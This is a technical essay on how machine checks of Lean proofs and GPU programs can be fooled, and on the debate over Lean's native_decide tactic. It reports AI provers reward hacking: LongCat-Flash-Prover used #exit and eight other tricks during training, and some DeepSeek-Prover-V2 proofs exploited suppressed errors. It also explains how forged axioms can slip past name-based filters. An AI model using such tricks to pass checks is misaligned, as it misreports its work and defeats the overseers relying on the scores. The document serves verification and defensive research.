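# Where the specification ends and the checker begins: verification exploits that fit no single layer

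## How machine checks accept a proof or a program, and the three places they fail

A verification exploit is work that passes a machine check without doing what the check is meant to verify. The work may be a mathematical proof in a formal language, or a program that must give the same answers as an older program in less time. In both cases a computer checks the work, and nobody has to read it.

Such checks matter more now that AI systems produce proofs and programs faster than people can review them. Most current AI theorem provers write in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which people or models write mathematics in a form a computer can check. Developers use Lean's verdicts to report how many problems a model solves, and also as the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. This second use leads to exploits.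 Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, expect provers trained this way to find any loophole that raises their reward.

A common way to sort exploits is by which of three layers failed. The specification states what the work must achieve, the checker checks whether it does, and the harness is the surrounding software that passes the work to the checker and records the result. Following one proof and one program from start to finish makes it easier to see what each layer contains.

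### From a Lean file to a recorded score

Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean it can look like this:

```lean
theorem even_add (a b : Nat) (ha : a % 2 = 0) (hb : b % 2 = 0) :
    (a + b) % 2 = 0 := by omega
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the statement. It introduces two natural numbers, assumes that each leaves remainder 0 on division by 2, and claims the same of their sum. The proof comes after the sign and is a single call to `omega`, a tactic (a program that constructs proofs) for simple arithmetic on whole numbers.

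Lean processes a file one command at a time. *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, describes the stages. The parser first turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator then translates the tree into Lean's core type theory, a much smaller language without abbreviations. It fills in what the author left out, such as which addition the plus sign stands for. It also runs the tactic `omega`, which returns a proof term, the full proof written in the core language. Users can extend both the parser and the elaborator, and each command can change the state in which Lean reads the next one, so a line near the top of a file can change what a symbol means further down.

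In this type theory a proposition is a type, and a proof of the proposition is a term of that type. The kernel, a small type checker that Lean's developers wrote in C++, works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the proposition in the statement. If the two are equal under the rules of the theory, Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the table of accepted declarations. If not, Lean reports an error. The kernel does no searching, and it makes no difference how `omega` found the term. According to the Lean Language Reference, bugs in tactics do not threaten Lean's soundness, because the kernel rejects the faulty terms they produce. Under this design, which logicians call the de Bruijn criterion, a search procedure can be as complex as people like, as long as a small program can check the resulting proof.

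Lean saves the accepted declarations to disk in an `.olean` file. A user can then enter `#print axioms even_add` to see which axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof, the theorem rests on. Three of them are standard:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` picks a member from any type that has one.
- `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal once a user has grouped them into classes.

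Unfinished work also appears in this list. Authors mark a gap in a proof with the word `sorry`, which Lean turns into an axiom named `sorryAx`. If a theorem's own proof is complete but uses a lemma with a gap, the list for that theorem still includes `sorryAx`, even though the editor marks the theorem as successful.

The last step takes place outside Lean, where benchmark software collects a verdict for each problem and turns the verdicts into a score. The server used for *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, a 560-billion-parameter model that the Meituan LongCat Team described in 2026, returns one of three verdicts for each proof: pass, fail, or "sorry" for a file that compiles with gaps. The team reports, among other measures, Pass@32, an estimate of how often at least one of 32 attempts at a problem succeeds.

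### From a GPU program to a recorded speedup

An optimized program goes through a looser check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench* is a benchmark of 250 neural-network operations in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The task is to replace each operation with faster code for a graphics processor (GPU). Engineers call such code a "kernel", but this report uses "GPU program" to avoid confusion with the unrelated kernel of a proof assistant.

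One of the operations multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. The PyTorch version builds the whole diagonal matrix, N rows by N columns and almost all zeros, and then carries out a full matrix multiplication. For a second matrix of N rows and M columns this takes about N²M multiplications. Several models instead wrote programs that multiply each row by its one diagonal entry:

out<sub>ij</sub> = d<sub>i</sub> · b<sub>ij</sub>

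That takes NM multiplications, and the programs ran more than twelve times as fast as the original, which is the kind of result the benchmark is for.

To earn its score, such a program must first compile. The test software then generates five sets of random inputs in hand-picked shapes, runs the new program and the PyTorch reference on each, and compares the outputs number by number. Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations, so the comparison allows a tolerance, the largest difference from the reference output that still counts as correct. Stanford Scaling Intelligence set both the absolute and the relative tolerance at 0.01. A program that passes on all five sets is then timed, and its speedup is the reference's running time divided by its own.

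The kernel's verdict on `even_add` covers every pair of even numbers, whereas the benchmark's five runs cover only five inputs. The benchmark limits itself to five runs to save time. It also tests only fixed shapes, to allow efficient, specialised programs, so a program that breaks on another shape still counts as correct.

### What each layer contains

The specification is the statement of what a proof or program must achieve, including every definition the statement relies on. For `even_add`, this means the text before `:=` and Lean's definitions of the natural numbers, addition, remainder and equality. For the matrix task, it means the PyTorch reference, the input shapes and the requirement to reduce running time. It is less clear whether the tolerance is part of the specification.

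The checker determines whether a submission meets the specification. In Lean, the checker is the kernel, and in the GPU test it is the numerical comparison.

The harness is the software around the checker. It builds the submission, passes it on, reads the result and records a score. It includes Lean servers, build scripts, the code that generates the random inputs, and the timer, whose reading goes directly into the score with no pass threshold. Lean's elaborator is only partly in the harness, because it carries the proof to the kernel but also determines what the text of the statement means in the core language.

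The trusted computing base (TCB) cuts across all of this. It consists of everything whose failure could make an accepted result wrong and which nothing else checks. The `omega` tactic is outside it because the kernel checks what `omega` produces, while the kernel itself is inside. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, reproduces a list of what else a Lean user trusts, which Mario Carneiro first posted on the Lean community's forum:

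- Lean's logic is sound.
- The elaborator has turned the user's input into the expression the user had in mind.
- Lean has really checked the proofs.
- The hardware and the operating system have worked as they should.

Anyone who relies on a compiled Lean program, and not only on a proof about it, must also trust Lean's compiler, a C compiler, and any hand-written code that replaces a Lean definition at run time.

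The size of this base depends on how the user runs the check. Lean can export a proof in the kernel's language, and an independent checker can verify it without relying on the rest of Lean. The user then trusts whoever wrote that checker and the compiler they used. If the user runs several such checkers, a false proof passes only if all of them share a fault. None of them can check whether the statement matches what its author meant, so the specification is also part of the TCB under the definition above.

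The check on the GPU program has no small, separate kernel. A fault in the reference program, PyTorch, the GPU's compiler or driver, the comparison or the clock can produce a wrong score.

### Honest and malicious proof attempts

How much a user should worry about the TCB depends on where the proof came from. *Validating a Lean Proof*, another chapter of the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest from malicious proof attempts. An honest attempt aims at a valid proof. It and the tactics it includes may contain mistakes, but it contains no code whose only use is to get around the system. Malicious code is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the computer. Lean's developers count all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The label need not imply intent, since training on a reward favours whatever the check accepts, valid or not.

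The developers recommend a series of checks, each stricter than the one before.

| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Double check marks in the editor | Catches errors and gaps in the theorem's own proof, and honest bugs in tactics | The statement, the authors of imported libraries, and any axioms in use |
| `#print axioms` | Reveals gaps and extra axioms anywhere the theorem depends on | The statement and the honesty of library authors |
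| `lean4checker`, which replays saved proofs through the kernel | Catches theorems that reached the environment without a kernel check | That no determined attacker has tampered with the computer, the saved files or the reading of the statement |
| `comparator`, which checks an untrusted proof against a separate, trusted statement | Catches actively malicious proofs, and faults that only some of the checkers have | The trusted statement, Lean's logic, the sandbox, `comparator` itself, and that the checkers share no fault |

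The last of these, `comparator`, works differently. The user writes the statement in a separate file that the author of the proof cannot change. `comparator` builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that should keep the code from reaching the rest of the computer, and exports the proof term. Outside the sandbox, it replays the proof with Lean's kernel, an independent checker or both, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file. An ordinary Lean file contains both statements that readers trust and proofs that they do not, and the proofs can affect what the statements mean, as Niels Voss pointed out in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a forum discussion that Rute (2025) opened.

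The developers' advice is not entirely consistent. They class every unreviewed AI proof as malicious but consider `comparator` necessary only in high-risk settings, such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large rewards and work with unaligned AI. This leaves it unclear whether an ordinary benchmark run needs `comparator`.

### A clean failure in each layer

Ammanamanchi and colleagues illustrate a failure in the specification with an exercise from a linear algebra textbook. Given a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V, the exercise asks for a subspace U that meets the null space of T only in zero and whose image under T is the whole range of T. The Lean version in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, leaves out the words "finite-dimensional", and the kernel cannot detect the omission.

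This error is less serious than the paper suggests. The paper says the theorem needs the missing hypothesis, but Lean includes the axiom of choice, which implies that every subspace has a complement. A complement of the null space can therefore serve as U in any dimension. So the Lean statement is true, and a proof of it also proves the exercise.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe a more harmful omission in a competition problem from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. The problem concerns 997 points in the plane and the midpoints between them. An early Lean version did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 coincide, there is one midpoint instead of the 1,991 that the problem calls for, so the statement was false and no prover could prove it.

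A second CombiBench problem contained an error that made it exploitable. The problem concerns an infinite periodic word whose shortest period is N. The Lean version assumed that no number smaller than N is a period, without restricting this to positive numbers. Shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero is always a period, and the assumption contradicts the rest of the statement. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof could derive the contradiction in a line or two and pass without showing anything about words.

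In May 2025, Mario Carneiro found a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel while working on lean4lean, a version of the kernel written in Lean itself, according to the list of earlier incidents that Voss posted in Rute's thread. The fault was in the checker alone, because a soundness bug is an error in how the kernel applies its rules. Such a bug can let through a proof of something false even if the statement and the harness have no faults. Lean's developers have since patched this one, though more kernel bugs came to light in July 2026.

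The harness failure occurred during the training of *LongCat-Flash-Prover*. Around the 80th training step, the share of successful proofs rose sharply, and the team investigated. Their software accepted a file if Lean reported no errors and the target theorem appeared in it unaltered. One trick the team found was placing the command `#exit`, which makes Lean stop reading the file, above the theorem. The text comparison still found the theorem, but Lean never reached it, so the kernel never checked it.

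This was one of nine patterns of cheating that the team identified. They later tested the model that had learned these tricks on 1,024 training problems. Its proofs compiled 97.9% of the time, and 97.6% also passed the comparison with the target theorem. When the team added a stricter check that parses the file and looks for forbidden components, 27.9% passed. The drop reflects all nine patterns together, and the stricter check may also reject some harmless proofs that use a forbidden component, but most of the apparent success still came from exploiting the harness.

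### Location, role and repair

These cases are easy to assign to a layer, and we can explain why with three tests devised for this reference before turning to harder cases. The tests build on Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who sort faults by where they enter the benchmarking process and by what kind of fix they need. The researchers include the kind of fix because reviewing the dataset will not fix a kernel bug, and banning certain tactics will not restore a missing hypothesis. The tests of location and repair use these two criteria, and this reference adds the test of role.

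The test of location identifies the file or component that holds the fault. The fault means whatever let the submission through, not the trick inside the submission. If the trick counted as the fault, every exploit would have the same location. The test of role identifies what the faulty part does. It may set what counts as success, decide whether a submission has succeeded, or carry material between the parts that do those two jobs. The test of repair identifies the people whose change would remove the fault.

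| Failure | Location | Role | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero allowed as a period | The theorem statement in CombiBench | Sets what counts | The benchmark's authors correct the statement |
| Soundness bug of May 2025 | The source code of Lean's kernel | Decides | Lean's developers patch the kernel |
| `#exit` above the theorem | The software that turned "no errors" into "solved" | Carries the verdict | The team that runs the training changes its reward software |

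All three answers point to the specification in the first row, the checker in the second and the harness in the third. For the textbook exercise missing its finite-dimension assumption, all three also point to the specification, even though the omission gives nobody an undeserved pass.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues' categories differ from the three layers. Their "fidelity issues" correspond roughly to faults in the specification. Their "evaluation loopholes" include both the kernel step and the reporting of scores, so the bug of May 2025 and the `#exit` trick would fall under one heading. A third category, maintenance, covers faults that appear as software and benchmarks age, and corresponds to none of the layers.

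A case is ambiguous when the three tests disagree. For example, many Lean statements take their definitions from mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which changes constantly. If a new release revises a definition that a benchmark problem uses, the problem expresses a different theorem even though its text is the same. The fault is in a definition that the statement relies on and that sets what counts as correct, so location and role both indicate the specification. But Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend pinning the benchmark to a fixed version of mathlib. The people who maintain the build configuration, which is part of the harness, would make that change.

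## native_decide: when a compiler does the checker's work

The three tests also disagree about the Lean tactic `native_decide`, which makes it less clear where the checker ends. The tactic proves a claim by compiling a program, running it and accepting the result, so the finished proof depends on a compiler whose work the kernel does not check. In *Automated verification of native_decide*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, GasStationManager (2025) listed Aristotle, Kimina Prover and Claude Opus 4.5 among the AI systems that produce such proofs. GasStationManager wrote that most of their uses are benign, but Lean users also know of ways to prove false statements with the tactic.

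### Why people prove things with compiled code

Many mathematical claims can be settled by a finite calculation. To prove that 2 + 2 is not 5, Lean only has to compute the sum and compare it with 5. A proposition is "decidable" in Lean if there is a procedure that determines whether it is true, and the tactic `decide` looks up that procedure and evaluates it by reduction. Reduction means replacing each function with its definition, one step at a time, until only a truth value remains. The elaborator normally does the reduction first, and the kernel repeats it when it checks the proof. `native_decide` instead translates the procedure into machine code and runs it once.

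Henrik Böving, one of Lean's developers, wrote in GasStationManager's thread that machine code can be faster than reduction by "several orders of magnitude". The kernel speeds up some arithmetic by passing calculations on natural numbers to GMP, a C library for large whole numbers, but it does this only for Lean's built-in numbers. In Voss's *Trusting native_decide* (2025), another forum thread, Mario Carneiro explained that if a user defined an identical copy of the natural numbers, the kernel would have to count in unary, one unit at a time.

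*A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) shows how much work it can take to stay within the kernel. A number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, and the conjecture is that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. A single call to `decide` fails even for bounds below 10⁹. The proof therefore begins with a general theorem, proved once, which turns the success of a small true-or-false test into a result about the conjecture. The kernel then evaluates thousands of these tests in separate processes, each using at most 7.9 GB of memory. Most of the computation went into repeatedly testing whether numbers were squarefree. Moving those results into one kernel-checked table made the whole run 23.8 times as fast, and the kernel reached 10¹⁴ in about 30 hours of processor time. Much of this engineering is needed only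 because the kernel is slow, and `native_decide` offers a way around it.

### Code that takes the place of a definition

A proof by `native_decide` needs the same wider trust as any compiled Lean program, including trust in the runtime, the library of low-level routines that all such programs use. It also needs trust in the code that replaces definitions. Authors make these replacements by attaching annotations to a function, and there are three main ones:

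- `implemented_by` substitutes another Lean function, without a proof that the two agree.
- `extern` substitutes code from outside Lean, usually written in C.
- `csimp` substitutes a function that the author has proved equal to the original, although that proof may itself rest on extra axioms.

Lean needs these annotations to run at a reasonable speed, because definitions that are easy to reason about are often slow to execute. Compiled code uses the faster version, while the kernel uses only the logical definition. If the two versions give different results for even one input, a user who finds that input can prove one result in the kernel and the other with `native_decide`, and so derive a contradiction. For this reason, the Lean Language Reference counts every `implemented_by` and `extern` annotation in a library as part of the trusted code base.

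Any imported library can add such annotations, and so can the file that contains the proof. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, concluded that users of `native_decide` are "trusting an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". He also showed that a bad annotation is hard to find afterwards. In his demonstration, an annotation with only local effect caused the compiler to accept a false result, which the file then appeared to prove with an ordinary, reputable tactic. Lean's commands for listing axioms, printing definitions and looking up annotations showed nothing unusual.

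Lean's own library had mismatches too. When Voss asked how confident Carneiro was that its `implemented_by` and `extern` annotations were consistent, Carneiro answered that they were "definitely not". Some mismatches involved functions that interact with the outside world. Lean's logic treats the state of the world as a value that a program can store and return to later. A running program cannot return to an earlier state of the world, so its results can differ from those in the logic. *Using `native_decide` to prove False?* (Rute, 2025) collects several examples, including one that fits into a single proof and uses only ordinary tactics.

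In July 2025 Cameron Zwarich, who was working on a fix, wrote in the same thread that he wanted a plan to remove all known faults. He would start with faults that a prover might run into during reinforcement learning on mathlib, and leave the more deliberately adversarial ones for later. Rute thought that faulty `implemented_by` annotations were the most likely cases in practice, and noted that developers fix them as soon as someone finds them. Those fixes are reassuring for someone who rechecks an old proof with a newer version of Lean, but they help less with a benchmark score or a training run that depended on the older version.

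### An empty string that equals a non-empty one

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a September 2026 blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a mismatch in one of Lean's own string functions. The company's engineers found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code review method. The function extracts part of a string, given a start and an end position. The engineers asked for a one-byte piece at a position astronomically far beyond the end of the string.

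According to the function's logical definition, the result is the empty string, since there is nothing at that position. The compiled code returned the whole original string. The contradiction follows in a few steps:

1. Ordinary evaluation proves that the piece is empty. This is correct according to the definition.
2. `native_decide` runs the compiled code and proves that the same piece is the original string, which is not empty.
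3. Both results concern the same expression, so the empty string equals a non-empty string.
4. Anything follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

Lean's editor showed the blue check marks that normally indicate a proved theorem, but the command `#print axioms` revealed the problem by listing an axiom with `native_decide` in its name after the three standard ones. Trail of Bits stressed that this was not a soundness bug in the kernel. The kernel had correctly derived the theorem from its axioms, but one of those axioms was false.

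About three hours after the report, Lean's developers merged a fix for a memory error in the same function, which could read memory that the program had already released. A second fix, five days after the report, resolved the disagreement between the definition and the compiled code. The memory error would be more serious in most software, but the disagreement matters more for proofs because a program can run without crashing and still return an answer that contradicts its definition. Both fixes appear in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the notes for the 14 September release.

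Exploiting this fault did not require adding an annotation. The function is part of Lean itself, so a rule forbidding users from adding their own replacements would not have stopped the proof.

### From a call inside the kernel to an axiom

Lean's developers changed how `native_decide` works in version 4.29, released on 27 March 2026. Up to version 4.28, the tactic placed a request for a computation in the proof term. When the kernel reached the request, it called the compiled code and accepted the answer. Two axioms marked the proof as relying on the compiler. `Lean.ofReduceBool` turned the compiled program's answer into an equation that the rest of the proof could use, and `Lean.trustCompiler` only stated the proposition "True". Lean's documentation described both axioms as mathematically trivial.

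Since version 4.29, the tactic runs the program before the kernel receives the proof. According to Lean's documentation, the function behind the tactic compiles and runs an expression, checks that the result is true, and then adds an axiom, separate for each computation, stating that the expression equals true. *Heads up* (Breitner 2026), the forum post that announced the change, shows an example of `#print axioms` output before and after. A single axiom, with a name built from the theorem and the tactic, replaces the two general axioms in the list. A user can click on that name in the editor to find the line that created the axiom.

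Trail of Bits found the string fault in every stable version up to 4.33.1, both before and after the change, so it can be used to compare the two designs.

| Test | Up to Lean 4.28 | Since Lean 4.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The compiled code of the string function | The compiled code of the string function |
| Role | Decides, while the kernel is checking the proof | Decides before the kernel's check, and passes its answer on as an axiom |
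| Repair | Lean's developers correct the function | Lean's developers correct the function |

Location and repair are the same in both columns. The compiled code still decides whether a claim is true, but at a different point. It was effectively part of the checker in the older design, whereas in the newer one it runs during elaboration, and the kernel checks only that the theorem follows if the axiom is accepted. Whoever reads the list of axioms then decides whether to accept it. In a benchmark, that is usually the harness.

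The redesign therefore moved the risk to another layer without reducing the number of false results that a faulty compiler can produce, but it made the risk easier to see and isolate. According to the Lean Language Reference, independent checkers could not check the older kind of proof because they had no access to Lean's compiler. An axiom is an ordinary part of Lean's logic, so a checker can now verify everything else in the proof and report the axiom as an assumption. The new axioms also address Carneiro's complaint that the old list could not show which tactic had invoked the compiler.

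Axiom Math's *verify_proof* documents a tool that compares a submitted proof with a given formal statement and by default accepts only the three standard axioms. To allow `native_decide` in older versions of Lean, users can permit a short list of fixed axiom names. In newer versions the names differ from proof to proof, so users permit a pattern that matches all of them. Axiom Math warns that such a pattern gives no protection against someone who deliberately writes a false axiom with a matching name, and advises against using patterns with untrusted code.

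This makes an attack easier than it was under the older design, where a dishonest author still needed a real disagreement between the compiled code and the logic. If a harness permits axioms by name, the author can now state the false result as an axiom and give it a permitted name. Checking the axiom's form doesn't help, because every genuine axiom states that some expression equals true, and a forged one can have the same form with an expression that is false. The saved proof also contains no evidence that anyone ran the program.

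### Loophole, trusted code or axiom scheme

Given this history, people unsurprisingly classify `native_decide` in different ways. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list it as an evaluation loophole, in a subcategory on proof acceptance that also includes the improper use of axioms. Their explanation, however, concerns the trusted computing base, which the tactic expands from the kernel to the entire compiler. They advise benchmark developers to disallow the tactic or restrict it carefully. The category reflects who can act on this advice, since benchmark developers can refuse proofs that depend on a compiler even though they cannot verify the compiler itself.

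The Lean Language Reference distinguishes between uses of the compiler in proofs by what code must be trusted. When a tactic such as `bv_decide` calls the compiler for one specific purpose, the manual describes the trusted code as larger than usual but "still fixed and vetted". General use of `native_decide` can produce invalid proofs whenever native evaluation disagrees with the kernel's. On this account, whether the mechanism is acceptable can depend on who chooses the program that runs.

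In GasStationManager's thread, a mathematician asked why Lean offers a tactic that sometimes proves false results. Yaël Dillies replied with a third description of `native_decide`, calling it an axiom scheme, which is a template that generates a separate axiom for each case. Each use of the tactic assumes that the non-Lean code behind the functions involved is correct. When Dillies wrote this in December 2025, Lean still listed the same two axioms for every use. Since version 4.29, Lean has generated a separate axiom for each use, as Dillies described.

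The three descriptions are compatible because Dillies describes what the proof assumes, the manual describes the code that must be correct for the assumption to hold, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the decision to accept it. Even an honest proof that uses `native_decide` for a correct calculation falls under their heading of loopholes, but using `native_decide` is an exploit only when the calculation gives a wrong answer or when nobody ran the calculation that the axiom reports.

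### Compiled evaluation in Rocq, Isabelle and HOL4

Other proof assistants also offer fast evaluation, but they differ in whether their kernels include it. The kernel of Rocq, known until recently as Coq, does. Rocq's logic has a basic rule called conversion, which lets a proof of one proposition count as a proof of another if the two reduce to the same form. For example, a proof of 2 = 2 is also a proof of 1 + 1 = 2. *Rocq’s Conversion and Reduction Engines* (Melquiond, 2026) describes two ways to apply this rule using compiled code. The tactic `vm_compute` compiles terms to bytecode and runs them on a modified version of the interpreter for OCaml, the language Rocq is written in. The tactic `native_compute` uses OCaml's compiler to produce machine code.

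Rocq's documentation page *Module Nativeconv* describes the second of these as a conversion test that works "by compiling to OCaml code", and lists it in the kernel library. *Module Vm* lists the virtual machine in the same library. A user who relies on either engine needs no additional axiom for the evaluation, because the answer counts as a step of the logic. But both engines are complicated, and both have had critical bugs.

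Rocq also replaces definitions, but on a smaller scale. Melquiond describes the translation to OCaml as mostly straightforward, with special treatment for built-in types such as 63-bit integers and floating-point numbers. According to Rocq's manual, the floating-point declarations are regular axioms, which users must trust and which `Print Assumptions` lists. The engines run floating-point operations on the processor and rely on it to follow the IEEE 754 standard.

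Isabelle keeps compiled evaluation outside the kernel. Its code generator turns definitions into programs in Standard ML, OCaml, Haskell or Scala (Haftmann 2025, *Code generation from Isabelle/HOL theories*). The proof method `eval` runs such a program and accepts the result through an oracle, Isabelle's term for a source of theorems that the kernel accepts without a derivation. In *Computing huge Fibonacci numbers, by proof and by code*, Paulson (2025) calls the translation "obviously correct" but notes that nobody has verified it and that purists prefer to avoid it. An older edition of Isabelle's tutorial on code generation describes a layered stack of code to be trusted, which includes the user's own configuration of the code generator. That configuration raises much the same concern as Lean's annotations.

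Another option in HOL4 is to verify the compiler. *Dandelion* (2022) describes a program that checks approximations of functions such as the sine. HOL4 represents real numbers as fractions during computation, and some of these grew so large that a single multiplication took up to six hours. The developers therefore translated the HOL4 functions into CakeML, a programming language with a fully verified compiler. The translation produces a proof that the two versions are equivalent, so the machine code has the same guarantees as the original functions. The code that reads the input, a small part of the program, remains unverified. The program runs outside HOL4's kernel, which does not repeat the calculation, so the guarantee comes from the proofs about the translation and the compiler.

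In Lean's older design, as in Rocq's, the kernel itself called the compiled code, but Lean also recorded an axiom. The newer design is closer to Isabelle's. A similar calculation can be a step of the logic in one system and an outside assumption in another, so a system's developers partly decide which layer compiled evaluation belongs to.

### The dispute over a remedy

The simplest remedy is to ban `native_decide`. Mathlib does, although in May 2025 its automated tests did not enforce the rule. Rothgang (2025), in *Linter for native_decide*, proposed a check that would. Damiano Testa asked in reply whether the check should look for the axiom instead of the tactic. A proof can reach the compiler without mentioning `native_decide`, so a check for the tactic alone could miss it. Rute pointed to an example that calls the underlying function directly, and concluded that searching the text for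 forbidden tactics is the wrong approach.

The redesign makes it harder to ban `native_decide` by naming its axiom. A filter that searches for `Lean.ofReduceBool`, the axiom Ammanamanchi and colleagues use to describe the tactic, will not find it in a `native_decide` proof written for Lean 4.29 or later. A filter that permits only the three standard axioms still works because it rejects every other name. The choice between these filters already mattered before the redesign. In January 2026, mathlib's daily run of an independent checker permitted `Lean.trustCompiler`. *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?* (Hanson, 2026) pointed out that the run would still catch a `native_decide` proof, since `Lean.ofReduceBool` was not on the list of permitted axioms.

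Not everyone thinks the size of the compiler is the main objection. Meiburg (2025), in *idea*, wrote that, as far as he knew, Kevin Buzzard and Terence Tao do not accept proofs that use `native_decide`. He understood the reason to be the ease of abusing `implemented_by`, and he proposed a version of the tactic that ignores `implemented_by`. The string fault shows that such a version would not be enough against hostile proofs unless it also dealt with errors in Lean's runtime. It might still remove many of the accidental faults that Rute considered most likely.

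A second proposal, from GasStationManager, is to keep the tactic butVerify each use with a second proof. A use of `native_decide` counts as verified if there is another Lean proof of the same claim that doesn't use it. The tool ReplaceNativeDecide uses an AI coding agent to try to replace each use with an explicit proof. GasStationManager tested it on Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and on a few of Kimina Prover's published solutions to miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems. All the attempts eventually succeeded. The test was small and had no comparison group, but the result fits the observation that AI provers tend to use the tactic for small calculations, such as the base cases of an induction.

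Böving objected that replacement cannot work for the calculations that most need compiled code. A certificate that a logical formula has no solution can take up hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes. A step-by-step record of how the compiled program checked it would be larger still, and at least as hard for the kernel to process. GasStationManager accepted the point. The two had different users in mind. For a benchmark of competition mathematics, the evidence favours replacement. If the calculations are small, a prover loses little without `native_decide`. Kim Morrison suggested in the same thread that the owners of AI provers should switch the tactic off by default.

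Böving's example is `bv_decide`, the main candidate for a vetted exception. This tactic proves claims about bit vectors, the fixed-length binary numbers that processors work with. It turns the claim into a logical circuit and then into a formula. An external program called a SAT solver searches for a counterexample and produces a certificate if there is none. Compiled Lean code then checks the certificate and repeats the translation to confirm that the formula represents the claim. The user has to trust this compiled code, but not the SAT solver.

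In Carneiro's thread, he and Böving disagreed about whether this exception is safe. Böving argued that the set of replacement annotations `bv_decide` can use is bounded, because they must come from Lean's core library, which people can review. Carneiro replied that a reader of the finished proof could not tell whether `bv_decide` or something else had called the compiler, so anyone who relied on the tactic's reputation would also have to trust that nothing had interfered with the elaborator. He suggested checking small certificates in the kernel. Böving answered that practical problems produce circuits with hundreds to millions of nodes, and that perhaps 0.1 percent of users would benefit.

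Later events support parts of both positions. The redesign gave `bv_decide` axioms with recognisable names, and Axiom Math's tool now has a separate option to permit them. The option has no effect before version 4.29, because both tactics previously used the same axioms. On the other hand, Böving had described the core annotations as some of Lean's best-tested code, and the string fault was in a function that Lean itself supplies. The fault shows that vetting had missed a disagreement for many versions. It does not mean that `bv_decide` was vulnerable, because the attack required a very unusual input and `bv_decide` runs a fixed program that gives an attacker less freedom to choose one.

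The most ambitious remedy would be to make native evaluation trustworthy in general. Voss estimated that verifying Lean's whole compiler might cost tens of millions of dollars in labour. Carneiro did not expect Lean to follow CakeML. Böving wrote that the developers do not want to repair proofs every time they change the compiler, and he thought separate, trusted engines for native computation were more realistic. Carneiro suggested a more modest first step, in which Lean would permit only approved replacements and record the axioms behind each `csimp` proof. Lean would have to do this during compilation, because the saved files contain the compiled result but not how the compiler produced it.

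Meanwhile, Lean's developers have made evaluation within the kernel's rules more capable. In February, Różowski (2026) announced the `cbv` tactic in *Experimental `cbv`and `cbv_decide` tactic in nightly*. It evaluates a function's arguments before the function itself, as most programming languages do, and produces a proof that needs neither extra axioms nor trust in the compiler. A companion tactic, `decide_cbv`, applies the same method to decidable propositions. In Różowski's examples, ordinary `decide` fails to show that 15 is not a power of a prime, but `decide_cbv` succeeds for both 15 and 111,111,111,111,111,155. Lean 4.29 introduced `cbv`, and the release notes of 26 May, *Lean 4.30.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), no longer describe it as experimental.

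The new tactic also lets users replace a slow definition with a faster rule. According to the documentation page *Cbv Evaluator*, the rule must be a theorem stating that the two sides are equal. A user would therefore have to prove a false theorem to add a wrong rule, but could add a wrong `implemented_by` annotation simply by making a mistake. `cbv` suits the small calculations that AI provers tend to give to `native_decide`. It is less suited to Böving's certificates, because the kernel still has to check the proof that `cbv` produces.

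A faster kernel would help with those, but speeding up the kernel carries risks too. In Voss's thread, Carneiro noted that the kernel's list of built-in operations had been growing steadily and that two soundness bugs had come from it. The kernel also relies on compiled code. The release notes for *Lean 4.34.0* describe a bug in how Lean's runtime counts references to an object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a specially constructed input could overflow the counter and make the official kernel accept a proof of a false statement, even without `native_decide`. Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected. The same release requires a newer version of GMP because bugs in earlier versions can lead to unsound results in Lean in rare cases.

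## What can go wrong between the proof file and the kernel

The kernel can check only what reaches it. Lean first runs tactics and other code, which can give the kernel nothing to check, a malformed object, or a valid proof of a different statement. Lean may report success in each case. Lean users have built several tools to recheck the result, which differ mainly in how much of the submitted file's output they trust.

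### A theorem that never arrives

The tactic `apply?` searches the library for lemmas that might prove the current goal, prints suggestions, and fills the goal with a placeholder so that the author can carry on. Lean has two kinds of placeholder. It warns about the ordinary one, `sorry`. The other marks a place where Lean has already reported an error, and Lean suppresses later messages that mention it so that one mistake doesn't produce many messages. Before version 4.20, `apply?` used the second kind without reporting an error. If a later step of the proof then failed, Lean could suppress that error message, drop the theorem, and compile the file without errors.

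At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem prover, contained this exploit. The kernel never received the theorem, so it made no mistake. The `#exit` trick in the training of *LongCat-Flash-Prover* has the same effect, but the cause here is in Lean itself.

*FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025), a forum thread about the tool that became `comparator`, lists a known exploit in which Lean crashes and the theorem never enters the environment, yet neither Lean nor `lean4checker` reports a problem. `lean4checker` replays the declarations in the saved `.olean` file. It has no list of expected theorems, so it cannot detect that one is missing.

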